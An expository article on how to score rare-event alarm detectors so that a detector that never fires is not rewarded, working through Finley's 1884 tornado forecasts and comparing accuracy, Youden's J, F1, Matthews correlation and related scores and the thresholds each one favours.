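# Scoring alarm detectors so that never firing does not pay

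## Recall, specificity and the detector that never fires

An alarm detector is a device or program that goes through a stream of cases and fires on those it classifies as a particular event, such as a network intrusion, the onset of sepsis or a tornado. Such events are usually rare, which makes the detectors hard to grade. If only two cases in a hundred contain the event, a detector that never fires is right about the other ninety-eight, and counting right answers ranks it above many detectors that do find events. Meteorologists ran into this problem in the 1880s, and several of the remedies they proposed are still in use.

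A case that does not contain the event is a *clean input*. If the detector fires, the result is a *hit* when the event is present and a *false alarm* when the input is clean. If it stays silent, the result is a *miss* when the event is present and a *correct silence* when the input is clean. The names vary by field. Signal detection theory, which studies how to tell a signal from noise, uses "hit" and "correct rejection" where machine learning uses "true positive" and "true negative" (Flach, 2007, *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*).

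The standard worked example is a set of tornado forecasts from the spring of 1884. Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps stated twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He then marked these statements as if he had forecast "tornado" or "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March, April and May into a two-by-two table, which Finley himself never drew up:

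| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

All the basic rates come from these four counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real events on which the detector fires | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| Specificity | Share of clean inputs on which it stays silent | 2,680 / 2,752 = 97.4% |
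| False-alarm rate | Share of clean inputs on which it fires (one minus specificity) | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true | 28 / 100 = 28.0% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are real events | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the detector gets right | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |

Doctors usually say "sensitivity" for recall, and weather forecasters say "hit rate" or "probability of detection".

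These rates are easy to confuse because the same count can be divided by different totals. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference entry from an Australian weather and climate research body, gives Finley's "false alarm ratio" as 72%, which is the share of his alarms that were false. His false-alarm rate divides the same 72 false alarms by the 2,752 tornado-free cases and comes to 2.6%. The entry wrongly explains a related figure, the odds ratio of about 45, as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit. Those odds were 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado when Finley forecast one, divided by the odds of a tornado when he did not.

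Recall is calculated only from the real events and the false-alarm rate only from the clean inputs, so neither depends on the base rate, as the online textbook chapter *ROC Curves and AUC* points out. Precision and accuracy are calculated from both groups, so they can change when the event becomes rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

### The firing threshold and the ROC curve

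Finley answered yes or no, but many detectors first compute a probability that the case contains the event, then fire if that probability exceeds a set level, the *firing threshold*. Suppose a detector assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to five real events, and 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 to five clean inputs. With the threshold at 0.65, it fires on two events and one clean input, so recall is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. At 0.35, it fires on four events and two clean inputs, so recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold can add alarms but never remove one, so it cannot reduce either rate.

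The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Flach traces the curve to signal detection theory, where the problem was to choose a threshold for detecting a signal in random noise. Fawcett (2003), in *ROC Graphs*, described it as common in medical decision making and increasingly popular in machine learning.

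The two ends of the curve are the same for every detector. If the threshold is so high that no case reaches it, the detector never fires, and both recall and the false-alarm rate are zero. This *silent detector* is at the bottom left corner. If the threshold is so low that every case passes it, the detector always fires, and both rates are 100%, at the top right corner. A detector that fires at random on 30% of cases will on average catch 30% of the real events and raise a false alarm on 30% of the clean inputs, which puts it on the straight diagonal between the two corners. A detector above the diagonal fires on a larger share of real events than of clean inputs. Finley's forecasts, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and a recall of 54.9%, are far above it.

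Any detector with an adjustable threshold can be silenced by raising the threshold far enough. If a silent detector scores well, anyone who tunes the threshold for the best score, by hand or by automatic search, may unintentionally push the detector towards silence.

### Why accuracy favours silence

Neither recall nor specificity is enough on its own to score a detector, because always firing gives perfect recall and never firing gives perfect specificity. A forecaster who had predicted a tornado for every district and every period in 1884 would have caught all 51, and the 2,752 false alarms would not have lowered the recall. A forecaster who never predicted one would have had a specificity of 100%, higher than the 97.4% of Finley, who raised alarms and was sometimes wrong.

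Accuracy counts right answers on both kinds of case, so one might expect it to strike a balance. It is in fact a weighted average of the two:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The base rate in Finley's data is 1.8%, so recall carries 1.8% of the weight in accuracy and specificity carries 98.2%. If Finley had caught all 23 tornadoes he missed, with no extra false alarms, his accuracy would have risen by only 0.8 percentage points.

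A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times and wrong 51 times, for an accuracy of 98.2%. Finley's accuracy was 96.6%. Compared with that forecaster, Finley gained a correct answer with each of his 28 hits and lost one with each of his 72 false alarms, so his 100 alarms left him with 44 fewer correct answers. In general, a detector is more accurate than one that never fires only if its hits outnumber its false alarms, that is, if its precision is above one half.

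This condition is hard to meet at a low base rate. Finley had about 54 tornado-free cases for every case with a tornado, so his recall had to be more than 54 times his false-alarm rate for his forecasts to be more accurate than never forecasting a tornado. It was 21 times as large. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, calculated the range of accuracy possible with 100 alarms and 51 tornadoes. If every alarm had been false and every tornado missed, accuracy would still have been 94.6%. If the 100 alarms had included all 51 tornadoes, it would have been 98.25%, which is two more correct cases out of 2,803 than never forecasting a tornado.

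The separate sets of forecasts in Murphy's paper show the rule at work, including one set in which Finley comes out ahead.

| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 | 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

In the eight-hour forecasts for May his hits outnumbered his false alarms by eight to two, and there his accuracy exceeds that of silence.

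### The replies to Finley

Later accounts often portray Finley as boasting about his accuracy. *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history from the US National Weather Service, reports that he claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%. In a footnote to his 1887 paper *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, the meteorologist H. Allen Hazen wrote that Finley had claimed over 97%. According to Murphy, Finley gave the percentages in his tables but made no specific claim about them in his text.

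Finley's paper appeared in July 1884 and soon drew objections. In August the journal *Science* printed a letter signed only "G", which Beh quotes. The writer remarked that an "ignoramus" could forecast no tornadoes for a whole season and be right at least 95% of the time, and that the value of expert work lay in how much better it did than that. Beh suspects that "G" was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, but has found nothing to confirm it.

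Gilbert replied under his own name in September. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the opening of Gilbert's article, which is friendlier than its reputation. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed progress and objected only to how they were scored. He considered it a fallacy to treat forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. He added that always forecasting no tornado would beat Finley's forecasts in each of the periods Finley had published. This is true of each calendar month and of the pooled total, but not of the eight-hour May forecasts taken separately.

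Two more replies followed within months. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce published his in *Science* in November. He imagined a forecaster who takes some of his answers from an infallible witness and the rest from a wholly ignorant one, and he proposed measuring success by the share that came from the infallible witness. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle presented another measure to the Philosophical Society of Washington in December. The three men agreed on what was wrong with accuracy, but the same 2,803 forecasts scored very differently on their measures, with 0.216 on Gilbert's correction for lucky hits, 0.523 on Peirce's measure and 0.142 on Doolittle's.

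By Murphy's account, Doolittle argued in 1888 that Gilbert had misidentified the problem. He thought the mistake was to average success rates over two unlike classes of forecast, and that subtracting the effect of chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen was also sceptical of single numbers and preferred to report what weather followed each kind of forecast. Finley's record looks rather good when presented this way. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one.

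Hazen asked whether a correct silence deserves any credit. One of Gilbert's measures had left correct silences out of the count. Hazen conceded that a tornado on an ordinary day is so improbable that forecasting its absence takes no skill. But he thought that perhaps 50 days in the year were ripe for tornadoes, and on such a day a forecaster who names one district and clears its neighbour could easily be wrong. If a tornado in the neighbouring district counts against him, its absence ought to count for him. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep specificity in the score, even though correct silences on easy cases dominated Finley's accuracy.

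Hazen also questioned the counts. He noted that a tornado five miles outside the district for which Finley had forecast it would count against him twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. He also doubted that every tornado had been reported, and Finley himself had said that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been hits, and some of the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado may have been misses.

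### Two demands on a score

Two complaints run together in the replies to Finley, and a score can answer one of them without answering the other.

A score for alarm detectors should meet two demands. The *credit demand* is that a detector that never fires should score zero, or whatever value the scale reserves for useless performance, because it detects nothing. The *ranking demand* is that such a detector should never outrank one that carries information, meaning one that fires on a larger share of real events than of clean inputs.

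On Finley's tornado data, a detector that never fires has an accuracy of 98.2%. That is higher than the accuracy of Finley's own forecasts, even though they caught more than half of the tornadoes and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the tornado-free cases.

The suggestion in the letter from "G", to measure the excess over the person who knows nothing, shows that a score can meet one demand and fail the other. Applied literally to accuracy, it means subtracting the 98.2% that silence scores. Silence then scores exactly zero, which meets the credit demand, but Finley scores minus 1.6 percentage points. Subtracting the same amount from every detector's score cannot change their order, so silence still ranks above him. The plain average of recall and specificity has the opposite defect. It ranks every detector that carries information above silence, with Finley at 76%, but it gives silence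 50% instead of zero.

Which failure does more harm depends on how people use the score. People who choose between detectors or tune a threshold rely on the ranking, so a score that violates the ranking demand can lead them to pick a detector or threshold that never fires over one that works. The credit demand matters more when a score is published on its own, compared with a pass mark, or averaged with scores from other tasks, because unearned credit can hide the fact that a silent detector is useless.

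The ranking demand is also the more open to dispute, because a detector can carry information and still not be worth switching on. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If that were true of tornadoes, never forecasting one would have been the better policy in 1884. On Finley's figures, his forecasts were worth having if the benefit of catching one tornado outweighed the harm of about 2.6 false alarms (72 divided by 28). Many people would readily accept that exchange, though it depends on how much harm an alarm does to those who hear it. Nichols, another contributor to the debate whom Murphy discusses, argued in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth relative to the injury from a mistaken one, the less certain a forecaster needs to be before issuing it. According to NWS, General William B. Hazen of the Signal Corps had already ordered an end to tornado forecasting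 in 1887, believing that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

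## Ways to combine recall and specificity in one score

Two of the measures from the dispute over Finley's forecasts are still in use under other names. Peirce's is now best known as *Youden's J*, after W. J. Youden, who proposed the same formula for medical tests in 1950. Doolittle's is the square of the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is popular in machine learning. Both are *combined scores*, single numbers calculated from a detector's performance on both real events and clean inputs.

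The names of these scores are confusing, especially J's. Meteorologists call J the Peirce skill score or true skill statistic. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it informedness, and *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) gives "net reclassification improvement" as another name.

### The scores and their formulas

In the formulas below, h is the number of hits, m of misses, f of false alarms and c of correct silences. The last column applies each formula to Finley's counts (h = 28, m = 23, f = 72, c = 2,680). The coin column assumes that the coin fires on exactly half of the real events and half of the clean inputs, as it would on average.

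| Score | Formula | Never fires | Always fires | Fair coin | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w × recall + (1 − w) × specificity | 1 − w | w | 0.5 | 0.966 at w = 0.018 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.761 |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.523 |
| Product score | recall × specificity | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| Geometric mean | √(recall × specificity) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
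| Harmonic mean | 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.702 |
| Minimum | the lower of recall and specificity | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.549 |
| F1 | 2h / (2h + f + m) | 0 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.371 |
| Matthews correlation | (hc − fm) / √((h + f)(h + m)(c + f)(c + m)) | 0/0, usually set to 0 | 0/0, usually set to 0 | 0 | 0.377 |
| Heidke skill score | 2(hc − fm) / ((h + m)(m + c) + (h + f)(f + c)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 |

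The weighted average equals accuracy when w is the base rate, and balanced accuracy when w is one half. The scores from balanced accuracy down to the minimum depend only on recall and specificity, so a change in the base rate alone does not affect them. The last three scores also depend on the base rate.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. People use it for the same purpose as the other scores in this section, although specificity affects it only indirectly, through the false alarms, and its formula leaves out correct silences. With base rate p, F1 is 2p / (1 + p) for a detector that always fires and 2p / (1 + 2p) for the coin. Both values are tiny for Finley's tornadoes, but they are 0.67 and 0.5 on a test set in which half the cases are events.

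The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of ones and zeros, one recording whether each case was an event and the other whether the detector fired. It ranges from −1 to +1.

The *Heidke skill score* measures improvement over chance. A forecaster who had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over Finley's 2,803 cases would have been right about 2,656 times, nearly always by correctly forecasting no tornado. Finley was right 2,708 times, 52 more than the random forecaster. A perfect forecaster would have been right 147 more times than the random one, so Finley achieved about 36% of the possible improvement, which CAWCR reports as a 36% improvement in accuracy over random chance. Outside meteorology, the same formula is called Cohen's kappa, and researchers use it mostly to measure agreement between two people who label the same material.

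### Averages, products and minima

If a weighted average gives recall a weight of w and specificity a weight of 1 − w, a detector that never fires still scores 1 − w, because its specificity is perfect. Gains in specificity also offset losses in recall at a fixed rate, until specificity reaches 1. Under balanced accuracy, which weights the two equally, a detector with recall 0.60 and specificity 0.90 scores the same as one with recall 0.50 and specificity 1.00.

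When the score is the product of recall and specificity, how much a gain in specificity adds depends on the recall. A gain of 0.10 in specificity raises the product by 0.06 at a recall of 0.60, by 0.01 at a recall of 0.10, and not at all at a recall of zero. The geometric and harmonic means also don't rise with specificity when recall is zero. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks detectors in the same order.

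The minimum is stricter still, because the better of the two rates does not count. If Finley had eliminated all 72 false alarms and caught the same 28 tornadoes, his minimum would have stayed at 0.549. This makes it a poor score for someone trying to improve a detector, since raising the better rate does not change it. But it is easy to interpret, because a minimum of 0.8 means that both rates are at least 0.8.

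J is also based on a sum, but silence scores 0 on it because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and silence has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The two scores differ only in scale, so they rank every set of detectors identically. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting balanced accuracy because it carries the same information as J and runs from 0 to 1, as people expect of a score. However, a reader may take 0.5 for half marks, so a published balanced accuracy, unlike a published J, needs a note that a useless detector scores 0.5.

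On the ROC plot, J is the height of the detector's point above the diagonal. Powers points out that balanced accuracy is the area under the curve made by joining that point to the two ends of the diagonal with straight lines.

Only equal weights have this relation to J. With a weight w on recall, a detector scores above one that never fires only if its recall is more than (1 − w)/w times its false-alarm rate. At w = 0.5 this factor is 1, so every informative detector does. A lower w places some informative detectors below one that never fires, a problem accuracy also has, and a higher w places some below one that always fires.

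### A coin that outscores a detector

The product of recall and specificity meets both of the demands set out earlier, since a detector that never fires scores zero and any detector that carries information scores more. But it can score a cautious detector below a fair coin. A detector with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99 scores 0.198, while a fair coin, with 0.5 on both, scores 0.25.

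In a stream of 50,000 cases with 1,000 real events, the detector would catch 200 events and raise 490 false alarms. The coin would catch 500 events and raise 24,500 false alarms, and its alarms would be unrelated to whether an event had occurred. J is 0.19 for the detector and 0 for the coin. Like the product, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all rank the coin above the detector. The coin scores 0.5 on all three, while the detector scores 0.44, 0.33 and 0.20 respectively.

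The reason is visible in a small piece of algebra. Multiplying out the two error rates gives

recall × specificity = J + (miss rate × false-alarm rate)

where the miss rate is one minus recall. The product is J plus a bonus for making both kinds of error at once. For the cautious detector the bonus is 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008. For the coin it is 0.5 × 0.5, which accounts for its entire score. A detector can even be worse than chance and collect it. One that fires on 45% of real events and 55% of clean inputs has a J of −0.10 and a product of 0.2025, slightly above the cautious detector's.

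Making a detector worse can also raise the product. Suppose we add random alarms to the cautious detector on 37.5% of the cases where it had stayed silent. Recall rises to 0.50 and specificity falls to about 0.62. The product rises from 0.198 to 0.309, even though the random alarms add no information, while J falls from 0.19 to 0.12.

Collot and colleagues describe such a detector, which flagged 40 of 200 real violations and none of 800 clean cases. The product of its recall and specificity is 0.20, so a coin flip would outrank it, even though all its alarms were true. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) gives an example of a classifier that finds 2 of 11 sick patients and wrongly flags 1 of 89 healthy ones, for a product of 0.18.

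A detector that fires at random with probability q has an expected recall of q and specificity of 1 − q, so the product of the two is q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25. A product above 0.25 is therefore higher than random firing would be expected to achieve, and a detector with near-perfect specificity reaches it once its recall passes about one quarter. A product below 0.25 is little help in judging whether the detector works. Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1) has an expected value of zero for silence, constant firing and random firing at any rate. Meteorologists call this property equitability.

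F1 can also rank the coin above the cautious detector, depending on the proportion of events in the test set. When events make up 2% of cases, the detector's F1 is 0.24 and the coin's is 0.04. When events make up half of the cases, the detector's F1 is 0.33 and the coin's is 0.50. The order reverses at a base rate of about 24%. Including more events in a test set to measure recall precisely can therefore change which of the two ranks higher, even if both behave exactly as before.

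### Dividing zero by zero

A silent detector raises no alarms, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, argue that no value assigned to it is meaningful, because x / (x + y) has no single limit as x and y both approach zero. If Finley had forecast only one tornado in three months, his precision would have been either 1 or 0, depending on whether that tornado occurred.

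Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so it is undefined for a detector that never fires. An evaluator can set it to 1 because no alarm was false, set it to 0 because no alarm was true, or leave the detector out of the comparison. The detector's recall is 0, so the plain average of precision and recall is 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

F1 is zero for a detector that never fires. When F1 is computed from counts, such a detector has no hits in the numerator and all its misses in the denominator, so no convention is needed for its undefined precision. Setting that precision to 1 also gives zero, because the harmonic mean of 1 and 0 is 0.

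The Matthews correlation is zero divided by zero for a detector that never fires and for one that always fires. Chicco and Jurman resolve this by replacing the zero counts with a very small number and letting it shrink, which gives a limit of zero. Powers also takes the limit and gets zero. This convention has better support than the ones for precision, because the correlation tends to zero as the number of alarms does, whether those alarms are true, false or mixed. It approaches zero slowly, though, so a single correct alarm can raise the score noticeably. A forecaster in 1884 who forecast one tornado, correctly, would have had a recall of 2% and a J of 0.02, but a Matthews correlation of 0.14.

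The problem is worse when the test data contain no events. A silent detector then makes no errors, F1 is zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman set both F1 and the Matthews correlation to 1. That is reasonable for a single data set but dangerous when averaging scores calculated separately for each day, ward or machine.

In a 30-day month with one event on each of three days, a silent detector has an F1 of 0 on those three days and 1 on the other 27, for an average of 0.90. A second detector catches all three events but raises ten false alarms, each on a different quiet day. It scores 1 on twenty days and 0 on ten, for an average of 0.67. The silent detector again scores higher because a day with no events and no alarms counts as 1, a convention few readers would think to check. Adding up the counts for the whole month before calculating F1 gives 0 for the silent detector and 0.375 for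 the other.

J, by contrast, is defined for a silent detector as long as the test set contains both events and clean inputs. If either kind is missing, recall or specificity is zero divided by zero, and Chicco and colleagues hold that J then has no meaningful value. For scoring alarm detectors, this is the better limitation, because it arises only when the test set cannot show whether a detector works, regardless of what the detector did.

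### The dispute over J, F1 and Matthews correlation

F1 spread from information retrieval into machine learning, where it has had determined critics. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls it "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. His main complaints are that it leaves out true negatives, shifts with the base rate and with how often the system fires, and does not correct for chance. He prefers J, which he explains in terms of betting. At fair odds, a gambler who guesses breaks even in the long run, and one with certain knowledge wins every time. J is the probability that a bet is informed.

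Chicco and Jurman agree about F1 but propose the Matthews correlation as the replacement. They built six example tables, two of them meant to show F1 at its worst. In one, a classifier labels 90 of 91 sick patients and all 9 healthy people as sick. Its F1 is 0.95 and its Matthews correlation is −0.03. In the other, the classifier labels 47 of 50 sick people and 45 of 50 healthy people as sick. Its F1 is 0.66 and its Matthews correlation is 0.07. In both cases, a classifier that labeled everybody as sick would have had a slightly higher F1.

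These examples are sound, but at least half the cases in both are events, and alarm detectors usually deal with data in which events are the minority. In the two examples where about a tenth of the people are sick, Chicco and Jurman report that F1 is low along with the Matthews correlation.

F1 and the Matthews correlation are close here because, when correct silences vastly outnumber everything else, the Matthews correlation approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean. These means are nearly equal when precision and recall are not too far apart, as with Finley's 0.377 and 0.371. The choice between the two scores therefore matters a good deal on test sets rich in events, but rather little on a stream where events are rare. Recent surveys tend to keep both. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends F1 for imbalanced data because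 it is low whenever precision or recall is low, and describes the Matthews correlation as particularly informative for such data. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) leans towards the correlation, but says F1 has the advantage of suiting problems where correct silences are unimportant.

F1 and the Matthews correlation differ more from J than from each other. When events are rare, J stays close to recall, as CAWCR notes of Finley's forecasts, because there are so many clean inputs that even many false alarms make a small false-alarm rate. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same hits, J would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.497, F1 from 0.371 to 0.251, and the Matthews correlation from 0.377 to 0.277. Someone who had to act on each forecast would probably find the larger drops in F1 and the Matthews correlation closer to their experience.

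Chicco and colleagues give the exact relation. If p is the base rate and b is the share of all cases on which the detector fires, then

Matthews correlation = J × √( p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b)) )

J and the Matthews correlation always have the same sign, and they are equal when the detector fires as often as events occur. They diverge when it fires much more often than that. In the paper's example, a test finds 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. J is 0.94, but the Matthews correlation is only 0.14 because about 2% of the positive results are true. The argument for using the correlation is that it is high only if recall, specificity, precision and the share of silences that are correct are all high. A high J guarantees high recall, high specificity and a high value for one of the other two, but precision can still be low when events are rare.

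The same paper makes two large concessions to J. The first is that published Matthews correlations cannot be compared between data sets with different shares of events. A classifier with recall and specificity of 0.7 has a correlation of 0.4 on a balanced set, while a better one, with 0.8 on both, has only 0.3 on a set with 5% events. J ranks them correctly, at 0.4 and 0.6. The second is that only J measures distance from guessing. In the paper's example, students copy a share of the answers to a yes-or-no exam from the professor's key and guess the rest, which is very nearly Peirce's forecaster with his infallible witness. J equals the copied share however many of the right answers are "yes" and however often the students guess "yes", whereas the Matthews correlation varies with both.

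The paper's argument that J misleads is weaker than it looks. In one example, with 90,000 hits, 10,000 misses, 1 false alarm and 9 correct silences, the authors call J's value of 0.8 clearly misleading. But in the example with the 101 sick people, they accept J as showing that the classifier is well informed. They acknowledge that the two examples are much alike if you swap the labels "event" and "clean".

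*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a different objection, that the Matthews correlation depends on how often a system fires, even though firing often or seldom is neither good nor bad in itself. On a balanced test set, a detector with recall and specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.4. A detector with recall 0.4 and specificity 1.0 has the same J but a higher correlation of 0.5, and so does one with recall 1.0 and specificity 0.4.

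The most recent argument for J comes from the testing of language models. Collot and colleagues study "judges", classifiers that label a model's answers as violating a rule or not, so that developers can compare how often different models misbehave. The measured difference between two models' violation rates is, on average, J times the true difference, so a judge with a J of 0.5 halves it. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy picked the best one 75% of the time, against 71% for F1 averaged over both classes, 68% for accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1.

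The derivation is convincing when the goal is to compare models by violation rate. The simulation adds less, since it defines the best judge as the one that ranks models most accurately by violation rate, which the derivation already ties to J. The simulation also leaves out the Matthews correlation. Counting violations differs from raising alarms because nobody has to respond to each false positive in a count.

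One real case from the paper shows how much the choice of score can matter. Two judges labelled the same 1,000 answers, of which 83 were violations. The judges' scores, calculated from the paper's counts, are as follows.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 0.321 | 0.405 |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 |
| Product score | 0.649 | 0.524 |
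| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.379 | 0.416 |

A scores higher on J and the product, B scores higher on F1 and Heidke, and they nearly tie on the Matthews correlation. Collot and colleagues say that balanced accuracy "correctly" identifies A as the better judge, which is true if the aim is to compare violation rates. As an alarm detector, A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation.

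*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues that such choices should start from the value of each outcome, such as the gain from a hit or the loss from a false alarm. No set of fixed values reproduces F1 or the Matthews correlation, so each must sometimes rank detectors wrongly, whatever the user's values are. The product has the same defect, because the value it gives a hit depends on the specificity. J does correspond to fixed values on a given test set, but the base rate determines them. With 83 violations and 917 clean answers, one hit counts for as much as 11 false alarms, which is why A scores higher on J. A user who would accept at most three false alarms to catch one more violation should choose B.

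## How each score moves the firing threshold

In the example of the two judges, J counts one hit as much as 11 false alarms, so an extra alarm raises J on average if its chance of being true is more than about 1 in 12. The other scores have break-even probabilities too, and maximising a score means using its break-even probability as the firing threshold, whether or not that suits the people who have to answer the alarms.

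### The break-even probability for each score

Suppose a detector gives every case a *calibrated* probability, meaning that 30% of the cases it gives a probability of 30% turn out to be events, and likewise for every other probability. Now suppose it has stayed silent on a case that has probability s of being an event. Would firing on that case raise the score on average?

Firing is correct with probability s and silence is correct with probability 1 − s, so firing gives the higher expected accuracy when s is above 0.5. The base rate does not change this threshold, but if events are rare and hard to recognise, few or no cases may reach it.

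For J, let the test set have N cases and a base rate of p, so that it contains pN events and (1 − p)N clean inputs. Firing on the case adds s / (pN) to recall on average and subtracts (1 − s) / ((1 − p)N) from specificity. The gain is larger than the loss when

s / p > (1 − s) / (1 − p)

which simplifies to s > p. The best threshold for J is the base rate.

For the product of recall and specificity, the same small gain in recall counts in proportion to the current specificity, and the loss in specificity counts in proportion to the current recall. Firing raises the product when

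s / (1 − s) > (recall / specificity) × p / (1 − p)

If recall and specificity are equal, this threshold is the same as J's, which is the base rate. If recall is lower than specificity, the threshold is below the base rate, and the product can rise when a detector fires on cases that are less likely than average to be events. This is why random alarms raised the product for the cautious detector in the previous section. With recall at 0.20, specificity at 0.99 and a base rate of 2%, the break-even probability was 0.4%. About 1.6% of the cases on which the detector had stayed silent were events, so firing at random on those cases raised the product. It lowered J because 1.6% is below J's break-even probability of 2%.

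F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of alarms and events. Firing on one more case, with probability s of being an event, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is larger than the current F1, or equivalently if s is above half the current F1. At the best threshold, no silent case meets this condition, and the threshold equals half the best attainable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014). Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) adds that some threshold on the true probability always reaches the highest F1 that any classifier could.

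An invented stream of 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them events, shows how far apart these thresholds are. The detector assigns an event probability of 80% to 400 cases, 30% to 1,000, 5% to 4,000, 1.5% to 8,000 and about 0.07% to the remaining 86,600. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Fires on cases at | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | J | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
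| 80% | 320 | 80 | **99.2%** | 0.457 | 0.319 | 0.320 |
| 30% and above | 620 | 780 | 98.8% | **0.517** | 0.612 | 0.615 |
| 5% and above | 820 | 4,580 | 95.2% | 0.256 | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| 1.5% and above | 940 | 12,460 | 87.5% | 0.131 | **0.814** | **0.822** |
| Every level | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning the detector for accuracy gives 400 alarms, tuning it for F1 gives 1,400, and tuning it for J or the product gives 13,400. The detector has equally good information in every row.

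Unlike most of the other scores in the table, F1 has a threshold that depends on how easy the rest of the test set is. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 10%. If that is the highest probability in its batch, the detector should fire on it, because the first alarm always lifts F1 above zero. If the batch also contains many cases at 50%, the best F1 is close to two thirds, the threshold is one third, and the detector should stay silent on the same case. This is hard to defend for an alarm, because a case is no less dangerous when others in its batch are more dangerous.

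Lipton and colleagues also show that when a detector has no information and gives every case the base rate, F1 is highest, on average, if the detector fires on everything, however rare the event. They tested the consequences on biomedical articles labelled from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When the features that predict a rare label had been lost, the classifier frequently assigned that label at the threshold that maximised the average F1 over labels, which they call far from desirable.

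### Over-firing on rare events

At a base rate of 1%, an alarm with only a 1.1% chance of being true still raises J slightly. In the invented stream, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1.5% finds 120 more events and adds 7,880 false alarms, about 66 for each extra hit. J still goes up, because at this base rate one hit adds as much to J as 99 false alarms subtract. A team that replaced accuracy with J so that its detector would not stop firing would get more than 33 times as many alarms on this stream.

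Meteorologists attribute the same effect to J being close to recall when events are rare, since firing more can always raise recall. According to Stephenson's slides on forecasts of rare events, if the number of alarms stays proportional to the number of events, the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to the base rate. J then approaches recall, provided that recall falls more slowly than the base rate, and over-forecasting can increase J. But the gap between J and recall widens as alarms increase. In the table, J is 0.008 below recall at 1,400 alarms and 0.126 below at 13,400.

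Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, regard this as a strength. They argue that J is the only skill score in the literature fit for rare and severe events such as avalanches, partly because missing one is usually worse than a false alarm. They compare two sets of forecasts that are both 98.8% accurate. The first has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and the second has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. J is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second, while the Heidke skill score is 0.619 for both.

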